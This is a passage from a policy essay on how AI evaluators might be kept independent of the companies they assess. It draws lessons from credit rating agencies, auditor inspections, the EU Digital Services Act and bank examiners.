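*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, finds that agencies paid by borrowers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Higher ratings could therefore have been more accurate, perhaps because borrowers gave more information to agencies they were paying. Similarly, an AI company might open more records to an evaluator it had hired.

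The two readings are hard to separate because the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest included those of weaker borrowers, where private information may be most useful. But other research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports the less favourable reading. It found that the gap in ratings between an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors was wider where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. This is a reason to worry about AI evaluators that sell other services to the companies they evaluate.

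### When rating agencies faced more competition

A mandate for AI evaluation would probably attract new firms, so it matters whether competition makes reviewers more lenient. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the rise of a third rating agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

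Where Fitch grew most, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less useful for judging a bond's value and predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that when competition cuts future profits, a good reputation is worth less, so an agency has less reason to protect it. Another possibility is that borrowers shop around for the best rating. They also checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was harder to predict. Accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries, which makes this explanation less likely.

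Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Their result more directly challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings than the claim that it made them worse at predicting default.

*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds signs that DBRS, a newer rating agency, rated governments' debt relatively leniently to win business, but also that pressure from regulators weakened this tendency. The sceptics' worry that new AI evaluators would compete by being lenient is therefore plausible, but the credit-rating evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat against letting companies choose and pay their auditors.

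Official recognition did little to create strong competitors among credit rating agencies. By the time of Becker and Milbourn's study, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised ten agencies, but seven of them played a much smaller role in corporate ratings. Licensing might likewise produce many approved AI evaluators but only a few that companies hire.

Liability came too late to prevent the credit rating agencies' worst failure, the inflated ratings they gave mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government for inflating these ratings. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017. Penalties that large may deter agencies in future, but an agency could earn fees from inflated ratings for years before it had to pay.

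### Inspections of company auditors

US law has required listed companies to have outside audits since the 1930s. Enron, an energy company, still hid its debts before it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, restricted the other services an auditor could sell to the same client, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still pay their own auditors, and the law didn't require them to change audit firms regularly, though Duflo and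 colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted this.

Inspections seem to have made auditors stricter. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

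The countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Inspections also don't guarantee good work. The board's staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

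Auditors' position changed because a body with power over their registration could inspect their files. An auditor who wants to resist a client can now point to the inspector. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Most AI mandates lack this oversight of auditors, though companies would still choose their own auditors under the proposal.

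### Audits and researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison with AI because it requires auditors to judge risks that have no settled measures. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. Among other things, the auditor examines whether the company has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children or to elections.

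The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It must provide the relevant data and access to its premises, answer questions and publish the report, although it can remove confidential information from the public version. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it can't promise to sell them in the next. These rules protect the auditor once it has the job, but they do less to stop a platform from choosing an undemanding auditor. Readers also can't easily tell whether an auditor applied "reasonable" strictly or leniently.

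Under the Act, a national regulator, not the platform, decides which academic researchers can get non-public data to study these risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform can object if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

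This gives researchers much of what AI evaluators lack, including the freedom to choose their own questions and to work without the company's goodwill. But the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Enforcement can also be slow, as with the Act's older right to study public data. In December 2025, two years after opening its case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

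Having the regulator select researchers has changed the researchers' position more than the audit mandate has changed that of auditors. A similar arrangement would still not give an AI evaluator access inside a company, because the Act gives researchers data but no contact with staff or chance to run experiments.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The access looks similar, but METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas the law gives examiners access to a bank's books and staff. A bank can't refuse an examiner, choose a friendlier one or negotiate what the examiner may read.

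METR can publish its findings, which is an important advantage over a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are confidential, so depositors and investors usually don't learn about a problem until the agency takes formal action or the bank fails. An AI law modelled on bank supervision could therefore secure an evaluator's access but leave the public knowing less than it does under METR's voluntary agreement.

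Access also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

Some examiners also grow too deferential. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. Examiners on a government salary don't need to win the banks' business, but working closely with the same people for years can still make them lenient, which is a reason to rotate embedded AI evaluators.

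### Where the comparison with AI fails

#### Unsettled standards

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because the auditors' results could be checked against a right answer. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors. But two honest AI evaluators might get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities. A second team could still confirm that an evaluator ran the tests it reported and that the results repeat on the same version of the model, but it would learn less about whether those were the right tests.

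Kalkar and colleagues note that US states and the federal government have not settled on common criteria for judging AI systems. Until they do, paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky, because a government might reward those who agreed with the usual method even if an evaluator using an unusual method found a danger that everyone else had missed.

It is also hard to judge an AI evaluator by what happens after it approves a model. Investors eventually learn which borrowers default, and even this feedback is slow and imprecise, according to Becker and Milbourn. If no catastrophe follows an approval, that is little evidence that the model was safe, because the company may have been lucky. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep a good reputation for years.

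#### Few companies and few evaluators

Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only four evaluators were qualified to assess an AI company and two had conflicts of interest, the company would have an even chance of guessing which of the other two it would get. It could offer both of those two other work well before the draw.

A small market also makes leniency harder to measure. A Gujarat team that visited 15 plants three times each and measured nine pollutants per visit could produce 405 readings a year. Rechecking 20% of them would give 81 comparisons, enough to reveal a pattern. An AI evaluator might complete two major reviews a year, and one mistaken judgement wouldn't show whether the evaluator was biased or just unlucky.

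Having few evaluators might help in one way, because each has a more visible reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated audit markets can give auditors better incentives for this reason, but add that recent American experience suggests concentration isn't enough without oversight.

They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial audit. That would suit AI, because METR and Redwood needed three visits to OpenAI to understand a single incident, and a new evaluator for each review would lose much of that knowledge. But a longer assignment also gives the company more time to win the evaluator over, so the rechecks would become more important.

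#### Powerful companies

The plants in the Gujarat experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each, and the state could cut off their electricity. Frontier AI companies can afford long court cases, and a government may hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses use. Accurate audits changed what the plants did mostly where severe penalties were likely, so an AI evaluator who is assigned and well paid could report honestly without making a company any safer.

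#### Fast-changing systems

Financial auditors examine a year that has already ended, whereas an AI company may alter its system while the evaluator is still drafting the report. Brundage and colleagues say changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full reviews.

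Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and require a new evaluation when either changes. This would make the findings more reliable, but the evaluator would also have to return to the company much more often than an annual auditor does. If the company could choose a different evaluator each time, it would have more chances to replace a strict one.
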